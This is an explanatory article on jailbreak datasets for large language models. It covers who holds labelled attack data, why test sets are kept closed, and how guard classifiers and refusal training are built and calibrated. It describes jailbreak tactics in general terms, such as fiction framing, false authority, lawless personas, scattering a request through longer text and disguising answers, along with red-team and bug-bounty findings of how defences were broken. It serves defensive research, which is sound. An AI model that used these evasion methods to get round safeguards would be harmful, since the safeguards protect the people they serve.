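# Labelled jailbreak data: why good data are scarce, and how closed test sets affect defence

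## What jailbreak data are and who holds them

Developers train large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude) to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computer networks. A jailbreak is user input written to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. It usually combines a harmful request, which is what the attacker wants, with a tactic, which is a general way of disguising the request or pressuring the model. One well-known tactic is to present the request as part of a piece of fiction.

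*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak test built for the industry consortium MLCommons. The paper uses "jailbreak" only for text that the user supplies. The wider term, "prompt injection", also covers hostile instructions that reach a model through a web page, an image or the output of another program. The paper quotes a draft international standard, according to which jailbreaks "cannot be prevented entirely", though developers can reduce how often they happen and how much harm they do.

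Jailbreak data are records of jailbreak attempts, called labelled examples because each is marked with a judgement, such as whether it was an attack or harmless, or whether it succeeded or failed. People who defend models and people who test them both need many labelled examples. Much of the argument over secrecy arises because both groups can use the same record, but it is a poor test once the defenders have used it.

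### Defences and how to score them

Two kinds of defence use labelled examples. Refusal training is further training that teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, disguised or not. A guard model is a separate classifier that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Large developers tend to use both. OpenAI, for instance, describes layers of trained refusals and safety classifiers, backed by offline detection.

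*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) gives a small-scale example of training a model to resist jailbreaks. The researchers took harmful requests from a public dataset and wrapped them in known jailbreak tactics. They kept only the requests that the model refused when plain but answered when disguised, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. After training, they tested the model on different datasets and separately checked whether it had begun to refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

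Anthropic, for example, trained guard classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what its model may and may not help with. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the first version of the classifiers.

Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the number of successful jailbreak attempts divided by the total number of attempts. A judge, which may be a person or a model, decides what counts as a success. Human judging does not scale, as Goel and colleagues point out, so the judge is now usually a model. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) uses a classifier that compares the answer with the plain harmful request and judges whether it sufficiently supplies what was requested.

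Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies with its own experiments, that an attack's success rate describes a particular combination of model, attack, defence, prompt sample and judge. When they judged the same answers again, the measured rate changed with the description of the harmful behaviour they gave the judge. A low rate can also mean that the model was too weak to follow the disguised request, rather than safe.

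Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty attempts would get through at least once about 89% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports how often the model withstands all *n* attempts by an attacker who adapts over a conversation.

### One record and its two uses

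In one labelled example, the harmful request is about breaking into a company's network, and the tactic is a false claim of professional authority. The record contains the full prompt, the name and version of the model that received it, the model's answer, and two labels. An annotator marked the prompt as an attack, and a judge marked the answer as a success for the attacker.

Annotators can tell whether a prompt is an attack by reading it, but a label for whether the attack succeeded applies only to one model on one occasion. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that a jailbreak that broke one model might fail against another that the researchers had trained on the same data recipe in a separate run.

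A defender can use the record for training or testing. To train a guard model, the defender labels the prompt "attack" and adds many harmless prompts, because a classifier trained only on attacks could classify them all correctly by blocking everything. For refusal training, the defender replaces the harmful answer with a refusal and trains the model to produce the refusal. To use the record as a test, the defender keeps it out of training, sends the prompt to the finished system and has a judge score the response.

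Using the same record to train and test a system spoils the test. The system may have memorised the prompt, in which case a correct response is weak evidence of how it will handle the next attack, which will have different wording or a different tactic. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a system's training data include test items or near copies of them.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case. A guard model called protectai-v2 had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified. On 200 unseen prompts the model scored 0.000, so it caught none of the harmful ones. Memorisation may not fully explain the drop, because the unseen set, JBB-Behaviors, lists plain harmful and harmless requests, and a detector built to notice disguises could miss harmful requests that have none. Still,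 Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that all ten guard models he tested did worse on new prompts than on familiar ones.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes running jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra. These tests show whether an old vulnerability has returned, but not how the model handles new attacks. To learn about new attacks, the company took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker (a model instructed to write jailbreaks) that had produced none of the training data.

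### Who holds the data

Model developers probably hold the most jailbreak data. They see what users try on live products, they run red teams (people or models that attack a system with permission, to find its faults), and they pay outsiders for findings. They mostly publish scores. For example, the GPT-6 Astra system card gives the proportion of adversarial prompts that the model refused in biology, violence and cybersecurity, but does not include the prompts.

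Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is one way that jailbreaks found by outsiders become privately held data. The company pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Under the program's terms, participants may not disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one, without Anthropic's consent. They also may not disclose the set of test questions. Anthropic may use, store, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

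Developers share some of this material with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Members have since exchanged "jailbreak repositories" in confidence, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. Sharing with companies outside the Forum was still only planned at that date.

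Some of the developers also supply guard models. Young tested guard models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, all of which anyone can download. According to *Poly-Guard* (2025), other products, including ones from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, are available only as a paid or hosted service. Some of these return a verdict without a confidence score. A company can publish a guard model's parameters without publishing its training examples. *WildGuard* (2024) cites the lack of transparency about how existing tools were trained as one reason for building its open dataset of 86,759 items.

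Independent evaluators publish methods and grades. MLCommons reported that jailbreaks lowered the safety scores of 39 text systems by an average of 19.81%, but did not name the systems. Goel and colleagues withheld the attacks they used and the titles of the source papers, but described the attacks privately to the owners of the systems they tested. FAR.AI, a non-profit, tests models for several developers before release, so it sees attacks that the public does not.

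Government institutes release even less detail. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, and until then had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, although finding one for biological misuse took roughly 40 times as much expert effort in one model as in another released six months earlier. Policymakers can use such aggregate findings, but developers can't train a guard model on them.

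Academics publish the most usable material: prompts, code, labels and sometimes model answers. Hong and colleagues, for example, gathered 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources into one public collection. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by contrast, comes with judge labels that identify each prompt by number and source, without its text or the model's answer. Other researchers can look up each prompt because all of them come from published datasets.

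Much of the jailbreak data that academics collect comes from online communities. Users post jailbreaks on social media, and ordinary chat logs contain many more. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to attack anything. It extracted about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics and grouped them into about 5,700 kinds. Such material is varied and realistic but unlabelled, so someone else has to work out what each user wanted and whether the attempt worked.

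### The dispute

Defenders outside the large laboratories complain that they cannot train against attacks they never see. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) said that many datasets existed for evaluating jailbreaks but very few for training against them, because developers kept their safety training data closed even when they released the model. *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard model, still took its training prompts from the 2024 WildGuard collection. Relying on older data is a handicap, because *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which draws on ten months of dated user conversations, found that detectors trained at one point in time did poorly against later attacks.

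In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers should routinely share jailbreak datasets with one another, and object that confidentiality agreements keep outside researchers' reports secret. They write from experience, since Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper once reported a universal jailbreak to a developer and received only an automated reply.

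A defence can block attacks it was not trained on, so the defenders' claim is too strong if taken literally. Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples, and GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessors against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. But both companies could check their work against private collections of real attacks. An outside team that generates its own synthetic data has no comparable way to find out what it missed.

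Testers give two separate reasons for keeping test data secret. The first is that once developers can see the test items, a high score may reflect preparation for those items. The American standards agency NIST took this view in July 2026, when it launched an evaluation programme that keeps its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it supports the general principle but offers no evidence about jailbreaks.

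The testers' other reason is the risk of misuse. Goel and colleagues argue that publishing a weakness without warning helps attackers, who can use it at once while defenders need time to build a fix. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before the developer has patched it.

### Secret tests and scarce training data

People often confuse the complaint that test items are secret with the complaint that too little data of the same kind is available for training, but either can be true without the other.

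A test can be kept secret even when training material is plentiful. The general safety test from MLCommons has 12,000 private prompts for official scoring and 12,000 public practice prompts in each language. A developer can study the practice set or train on it and still be scored on prompts it has not seen. In 2024, by contrast, researchers had plenty of open jailbreak tests but little to train on. They could have trained on the tests, but then they could no longer have used them for testing.

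Publishing a closed test gives defenders one batch of examples, perhaps a small one, but the test can then no longer measure resistance to unfamiliar attacks. A separate practice set can be larger, can grow as new tactics appear, and keeps the test items private. It has to be similar enough to the test to be useful to defenders, without containing near copies of its items.

MLCommons's draft jailbreak test took its harmful requests from the open practice set but kept secret the tactics used to disguise them. The owner of a tested system received a private description of the tactics. An independent builder of guard models, with no system in the test, had the plain requests but no disguised examples to train on. Releasing practice prompts disguised with other tactics would ease that shortage without revealing any official test items.

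The testers' two reasons for withholding jailbreak prompts, contamination and misuse, apply to different data. Contamination is a reason to withhold test items and close copies of them, but not a separate training set. Misuse could justify withholding any jailbreak that still works, in either kind of set. A holder who declines to release training data therefore has to rely on the misuse argument and show that the risk is real for those examples.

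## How labelled examples are turned into a defence

How much defenders lose when others withhold jailbreak data depends on the data their defence requires. Guard models and refusal training both require examples of attacks and of harmless requests that resemble attacks. Developers can have a model write much of this data. If machine-written examples were good enough, few defenders would need a large collection of real attacks.

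### Training a guard model

A guard model reads a text and produces a score *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the text is an attack. Each training example has a label *y*, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. The standard loss for such a classifier is the binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For an attack, the second term is zero and the loss is −log *p*. An attack scored at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, while one scored at 0.01 adds about 4.6. For a harmless text, the loss grows as the score approaches 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, so confident mistakes change the model most.

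*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard from Anthropic that scores an answer for harm while the model is still writing it, and stops the answer once the score passes a limit. Training computes the loss after every token (a word or piece of a word), each time against the label for the finished answer. A harmful answer often opens with harmless sentences, so this loss pushes the guard to flag those sentences too. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), addresses this in one of its classifiers by giving most weight in the loss to the tokens with the highest harm scores.

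To turn the score into a decision, the developer picks a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Developers often set it by scoring a sample of harmless prompts and fixing the share, α, that the guard may wrongly flag. With 1,000 harmless prompts and α = 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. Sharma and colleagues had two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the false-alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

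Such strict limits make sense because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a guard catches 95% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless requests. A million requests then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. The guard raises 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Catching the last five attacks would hardly change that figure. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would prevent about 4,500 false alarms and raise the figure to roughly 16%.

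False alarms concentrate on hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look like attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained one set of classifiers to block help with chemical weapons. These classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, beyond those the model itself refused, and wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry problems from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

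Examples of harmless requests also help a guard to catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that adding synthetic harmless examples to a general pool of harmless training text improved their classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. These hard negatives probably help by lowering the scores that a guard gives to innocent chemistry questions, which lets the developer lower the threshold for flagging a request. If those scores stay high, the guard needs a high threshold to stay within its false-alarm limit, and more attacks score below it.

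*GuardNet* describes how a small team reached a similar view by trial and error. Its first model learned the patterns of its training data and had an F1 score of only 0.46 on unseen data. The team broadened the data, tried stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising), and in a later version added hard negatives.

### When the threshold meets real users

Many published detectors use thresholds chosen on curated prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such thresholds still work on the prompts people actually send to chatbots. They tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, and a simpler one that measures how improbable the wording is, on four older chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tests covered twelve families of published attacks.

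*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes MTK, one of the detectors, which is designed for a defender who has no real jailbreak samples and does not know the type of attack. MTK compares the model's internal representation of a prompt, layer by layer, with its representations of a bank of harmless and plainly harmful prompts. The paper's evaluations used equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts, a far higher share of attacks than one in 10,000.

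Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on 200 curated instructions, aiming to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On real users' prompts, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The other detectors also raised too many false alarms. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. Calibrating MTK on about 200 real users' prompts gave a lower false-alarm rate than calibrating it on the curated ones, so the small sample size was not the cause.

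Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but it also made detectors miss more attacks. On Llama 2, MTK's average catch rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57%. With false alarms limited to 1%, no detector that read internal signals had an average catch rate above 41.6% on any of the models. At a 41.6% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, a million requests containing 100 attacks would produce about 42 true alarms and 10,000 false ones.

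AUROC, the usual summary statistic, doesn't show how many attacks a detector catches at a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no one would use. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one attack family but caught 0.2% of it at the 5% false-alarm limit, because most of that family scored above most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama 2, the catch rate for the same family went from 11% to 100% as the measured false-alarm rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.6%.

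Adding examples of an attack that the detector misses can raise the catch rate for that attack on one model and lower it on another. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful prompts in MTK's bank with prompts shaped like the missed family. On Llama 3, the catch rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the catch rate for the targeted family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. In a control that swapped in ordinary harmful prompts instead, that average fell only to 41.7%.

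These are small research detectors, and a large guard model with many more training examples may not lose coverage in the same way. The attacks in the study were also easy ones, since the attackers reused published prompts and did not try to evade the detector. Still, any guard with a threshold depends on the harmless prompts used to set it, and a developer who adds training examples of one attack can only notice lost coverage of other attacks by testing on examples of them.

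### Refusal training on disguised requests

Refusal training changes the chat model itself. Researchers describe its ideal form as adversarial training, in which the model practises against the worst attack available:

min over *θ* of the average over *x* of [ max over *t* in *T* of *L*(*θ*; *t*(*x*), *r*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a harmful request and *T* for a set of tactics. Applying a tactic *t* to the request gives the disguised prompt *t*(*x*). The loss *L* is small when the model is likely to answer that prompt with the refusal *r*. The inner maximisation finds the disguise that works best against the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to refuse it.

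The weak point is *T*, which contains only the tactics that the trainers know or can generate, whereas attackers might use any tactic in a larger set, *S*. Because *S* includes everything in *T*, the maximum over *S* is at least as large as the maximum over *T*. A low training loss therefore does not limit how badly the model may do against real attackers. The model may well generalise beyond *T*, but the objective does not require this, and the trainers have to measure it with attacks from outside *T*.

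Results from older commercial models fit this account. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 19 attacks under fixed limits on the number of attempts. Well-known prompts that assign the model a lawless persona worked no better on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 than the plain harmful request, which Luo and Han attribute to safety training against fixed personas. An attack that disguised the request as another kind of task succeeded within 36 attempts on 98% of harmful requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4. The persona prompts had only five attempts per request, but even with 36 attempts, the plain request succeeded on only 8% and 6%, respectively.

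Sharma and colleagues found the same limit in preliminary experiments at Anthropic. Fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as when the training attacks were in prose and the new ones involved code. This was one reason they turned to guard classifiers.

A model that refused everything would also satisfy this objective, so trainers add harmless requests whose target is a helpful answer. WildJailbreak, the training corpus that accompanies *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, has four parts for this purpose:

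- 50,050 plain harmful requests, with refusals
- 50,050 harmless requests that resemble them, with helpful answers
- 82,728 disguised harmful requests, with refusals
- 78,706 harmless requests in the same kinds of disguise, with helpful answers

The researchers made the disguised requests by giving a language model a plain request and two to seven tactics from their collection, which came from real chats. They then used a classifier to discard results that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful. Training was ordinary fine-tuning on this fixed set, so it replaced the formula's search for the worst disguise with an average over sampled disguises.

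The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on general instruction data with different portions of WildJailbreak added. The table gives the results on four tests. The hand-written jailbreaks come from an outside collection, whereas the new WildJailbreak attacks come from the same process as the training data.

| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful requests answered | New WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Hand-written jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests in disguise refused |
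|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

Training on plain requests barely helped against the new disguised ones. When the model was trained only on disguised requests, it still answered a fifth of the plain harmful ones, so the training data needs to include plain examples too.

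The model in the last row, trained without harmless examples, refused nearly every WildJailbreak attack, but it also refused more than half of the harmless requests in similar disguise. It had apparently learned to react to the disguise, whether or not the request was harmful. Jailbreaks from another source succeeded against it 36.7% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained on all four parts. As with Anthropic's classifiers, training on harmless examples seems to have made the model better at resisting jailbreaks as well as less likely to refuse harmless requests.

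Even the full corpus left a gap between 1.7% on attacks from its own generator and 14% on attacks from outside. The tests use different harmful requests, so unfamiliar tactics don't account for the whole gap, but the formula would predict a gap in this direction.

The number of safety examples needed depends on the starting point. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* started with a base model and removed refusals from the general training data. Training on 2,000 safety examples already brought a large improvement, but handling more than 95% of harmful and harmless requests properly took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples. The consistency-training study used at most 1,330 examples, but its models already refused plainly worded harmful requests and only had to learn to refuse disguised versions.

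### Synthetic data from written rules

Anthropic's guard classifiers are the best-documented attempt to replace collected attacks with generated ones. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. The rules listed content to block, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as explanations of school chemistry. A model without refusal training wrote requests for each category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed the refusals that still appeared.

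The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. For some versions, they also had a model invent attacks from descriptions of existing tactics. More examples and more kinds of alteration generally made the classifiers more robust, while poor examples made them less so. The team left the invented attacks out of its later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless requests that came with them were too close to the forbidden categories.

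The study's two main results concern different systems, and the human attackers faced an early prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to break it, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

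The later classifiers, for which the team had greatly expanded the list of permitted content, were practical to run and cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 of them. The team measured robustness on 5,681 attempts built from techniques and text alterations not used in the training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks. This is good evidence of protection beyond the training examples, though the same team composed the attacks and fixed them in advance, whereas a person can change a failed attempt and try again.

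People eventually got past the defence. Anthropic opened a demonstration to public attack from 3 to 10 February 2025, as The Decoder reported at the time. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug bounty on its first system produced one universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report two further weaknesses from later testing. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer text, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the question.

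In the first system, one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer alone. To counter these attacks, Cunningham and colleagues had the prompt classifier also read the answer together with the prompt, which required no special training. In tests with paid attackers, the older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the new one had 2 in 226,000. Synthetic data had been enough to train the classifier, but human attackers were needed to find the system's weaknesses.

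The final version adds a detector that needs very little compute, uses the chat model's internal signals, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The two were trained on the same kind of data but made different mistakes, so together they caught more than either did alone. Similarly, Luo and Han found that none of the 15 defences they studied was best against everything, and that well-chosen combinations did better.

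Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on this version and found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, but no universal jailbreak. At the older design's failure rate, that many attempts would have produced about four failures, so an improvement is likely, but the evidence for it is only a few failures. Expert attackers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

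The final version flagged 0.05% of requests over a month of live traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with 0.38% in the original study. Most of the difference does not come from the new design, since the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic when they rebuilt it and set its threshold on WildChat.

### Multiplying a few observed attacks

Written rules let a developer prepare before any attack arrives. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how a developer could quickly block similar attacks after one has worked. They gave the defender as few as one successful example of each of six published attack strategies. A language model summarised how the example worked, then wrote imitations aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The researchers fine-tuned an existing guard model, Llama Guard 2, on these imitations and on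 harmless WildChat conversations.

With one example per strategy, attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions that the defender had not seen. When the researchers only repeated the single example during training, 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

They also had a model write text-matching rules from the same material. The rules worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the altered versions, so fine-tuning had evidently learned more than surface wording.

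The altered attacks were still variations on strategies the defender had seen. The study did not test a seventh strategy for which the defender had no example, so it provides little evidence about that case. It also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from the model's answer. Peng and colleagues add that the approach suits harms that build up over many exchanges. It is much less useful where a single answer could do serious damage, because each new strategy has to succeed at least once before the developer has an example of it.

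### Where real data are still needed

The methods in these studies greatly reduce the number of real attacks that a defender needs for training. One good example of a tactic, or even a description of it, can yield a thousand usable examples, but generation does not supply the tactic itself. WildJailbreak is synthetic, but its tactics came from real conversations. Users' jailbreak attempts in those conversations contained about six tactics each, compared with about two in samples from three public safety-training sets.

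Real attacks are also hard to replace in testing, since a synthetic test may miss the same kinds of attack as synthetic training data. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had never been used in training. The *GuardNet* team, which had no such collection, used a language model to write all 50 items of one test set because real labelled data were scarce, unbalanced and often under licences that forbid commercial use.

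Real data may be needed most for harmless requests. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a sample of 500 harmless prompts would most likely produce no false alarms, and a developer would need about 200,000 prompts to expect 100. Generating more prompts does not meet this need, because the study by Tehabsim and colleagues suggests that the source of the prompts matters more than their number. Even Cunningham and colleagues, who could test on live traffic, say that training data more representative of that traffic would likely help.

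A company with a popular chatbot already has all of this. Guard-model builders who lack such a product can use WildChat and similar collections for harmless examples, but they depend on what other people publish for new tactics.

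## The public supply of jailbreak data and its faults

Guard-model builders can download many published attacks. JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues assembled from the research they surveyed, has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14.

Four of the sources supply 81% of the jailbreak prompts, and automated methods produced the three largest. The largest, WildJailbreak, has 134,778 prompts. Jailbreaks that ordinary users posted online in 2022 and 2023 make up about 0.3% of the total. Hong and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to sample as evenly as possible across sources and report a result for each, so that a few large sources don't dominate the average.

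### What JailbreakDB records

JailbreakDB has five columns.

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| system_prompt | Standing instructions sent to the model along with the user's text |
| user_prompt | The user's text |
| jailbreak | 1 for a jailbreak attempt, 0 for a harmless prompt |
| source | The dataset, collection or attack method that the prompt came from |
| tactic | 1 if the prompt uses a disguise, 0 if it is a plain harmful request |

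The dataset has no columns for the target model, its answer, whether the attempt worked, or the date. Without dates, a defender can't train on one year's attacks and test on the next year's. *JailbreaksOverTime* used this kind of comparison to show that detectors become less effective over time. The tactic column shows that a prompt has a disguise but not which one. The dataset also has no identifier for the underlying harmful request, so it takes extra work to keep variants of one request out of both the training and the test data at once.

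The "jailbreak" label also covers plain harmful requests, which have no disguise. WildJailbreak has only 82,728 disguised harmful requests in its training data, so tens of thousands of its prompts in JailbreakDB are probably plain. A builder who wants only disguised attacks has to filter on the tactic column.

Hong and colleagues keep outcomes in a separate dataset, PromptSecurity-Eval. They ran 100 harmful requests through 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence, which produced 166,200 records. Each record contains the request, the model's answer, the judges' labels and the settings used. The requests did not come from JailbreakDB, so the records don't show whether its 445,752 prompts ever worked.

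### Where the prompts come from

Online communities are the main source of jailbreaks written by real users. Shen, Chen and colleagues (*Do Anything Now*, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. To check the tags, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 groups, only 11 of which had nine or more members.

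Hand-written sets are smaller. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, analysed existing jailbreak prompts and watched 92 people with varied backgrounds try to write their own. Their set contains 448 prompts and no metadata, according to *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026).

Machine-generated sets often start from human examples. For the SAP dataset, researchers wrote some attack prompts by hand and had a language model imitate them until there were 1,600. *The Art of the Jailbreak* presents 114,000 jailbreaks built from 125 harmful requests and 912 strategies.

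Games and competitions produce the largest raw counts. In HackAPrompt, a public contest, entrants tried to make a model output a fixed, harmless phrase. Its dataset has about 602,000 rows. Mosscap, a game in which players try to get a password out of a model, has about 280,000. Real people wrote the entries, but their goals were narrow, and neither dataset has labels.

Researchers also publish lists of plain harmful requests, and they or others then apply jailbreak tactics to them. Two of the most widely used are AdvBench, with 520 requests, and HarmBench.

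### Few requests behind many prompts

Even the short lists contain many near-duplicates. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every request in AdvBench with every other and counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to any other passed a threshold. At a strict threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests were duplicates. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85, compared with 3.5% for the mathematics problems.

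Short commands built from the same stock phrases can look similar even when their aims differ, so the lower threshold may overstate the repetition. The result at 0.95 is more serious because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse a near-identical one, and the test then counts the same success twice.

The repetition spreads because newer datasets borrow from older ones. Golchin and Wetter describe AdvBench and HarmBench as seed data for several other datasets, including JailbreakBench. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of guard models, draws on AdvBench, SAP and an early version of the collection by Shen and colleagues. Two datasets with different names may therefore share material, though *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) compared 250 AdvBench requests with HarmBench and found related aims but no duplicated prompts.

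Dataset totals can look impressive because they count every pairing of a question with a jailbreak prompt, and every repeat run. Shen and colleagues tested models on 107,250 samples, which they described as the largest question set used for this purpose. They paired each of 390 questions with 55 jailbreak prompts, making 21,450 pairs, and ran each pair five times.

A large number of prompts may mean little. Suppose a developer combines each of 100 harmful requests with each of 20 tactics, then has a language model write 50 versions of each combination. The corpus would have 100,000 prompts, but they would all come from the same 100 requests and 20 tactics.

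If the developer randomly sets aside a fifth of the prompts for testing, each combination will have about 40 versions in the training data and 10 in the test. A guard model could then catch 99% of the test prompts without being tested on any unfamiliar request or tactic. If the developer instead held out five whole tactics, the test would have 25,000 prompts but only five unfamiliar tactics. A guard that missed every prompt using one of those tactics would lose 20 percentage points.

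Statisticians use a standard formula for samples that come in clusters of similar items:

effective size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how closely a guard's results agree within a cluster. Treating each tactic as a cluster gives *n* = 100,000 and *m* = 5,000. For estimating how well the guard handles tactics in general, the 100,000 prompts are equivalent to about 40 independent ones if *ρ* is 0.5, and about 200 if *ρ* is 0.1. The repeated requests would lower these effective sizes further.

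The formula applies to measurement. The extra versions do help in training, as the imitations made by Peng and colleagues did, but a language model can easily write them. Doubling the example corpus to 200,000 prompts by rewording would add no new tactic, but a single record of a twenty-first tactic would give the developer something new to imitate.

By this standard, *The Art of the Jailbreak* is richer in strategies than in requests. Its total of 114,000 is exactly 125 times 912.

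### Attacks that no longer work

Public collections go out of date because developers patch their models against attacks that everyone can read. HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI systems, complains in its review *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) that many datasets contain too many weak variants of one early persona attack. A guard trained on those variants will score well on them, which can make it look stronger than it is.

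Shen and colleagues saw patching take effect while they were still collecting data. About 71% of the jailbreak prompts they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time against the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023. But lightly rewording the most effective prompts was enough to raise their success rate from 48% to 86%.

Whether an old attack still works varies widely by method. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 published attack methods on four models. Two were older open models, from Qwen and Mistral, and the other two, o1-mini and Claude 3.7, were newer but are now well behind the frontier. On requests from HarmBench, five of the methods succeeded less than 10% of the time against both newer models. One method's success rate fell from over 90% to zero. Another weakened much less, with success rates of 82%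 and 85% on the older models and 68.5% and 79.5% on the newer ones.

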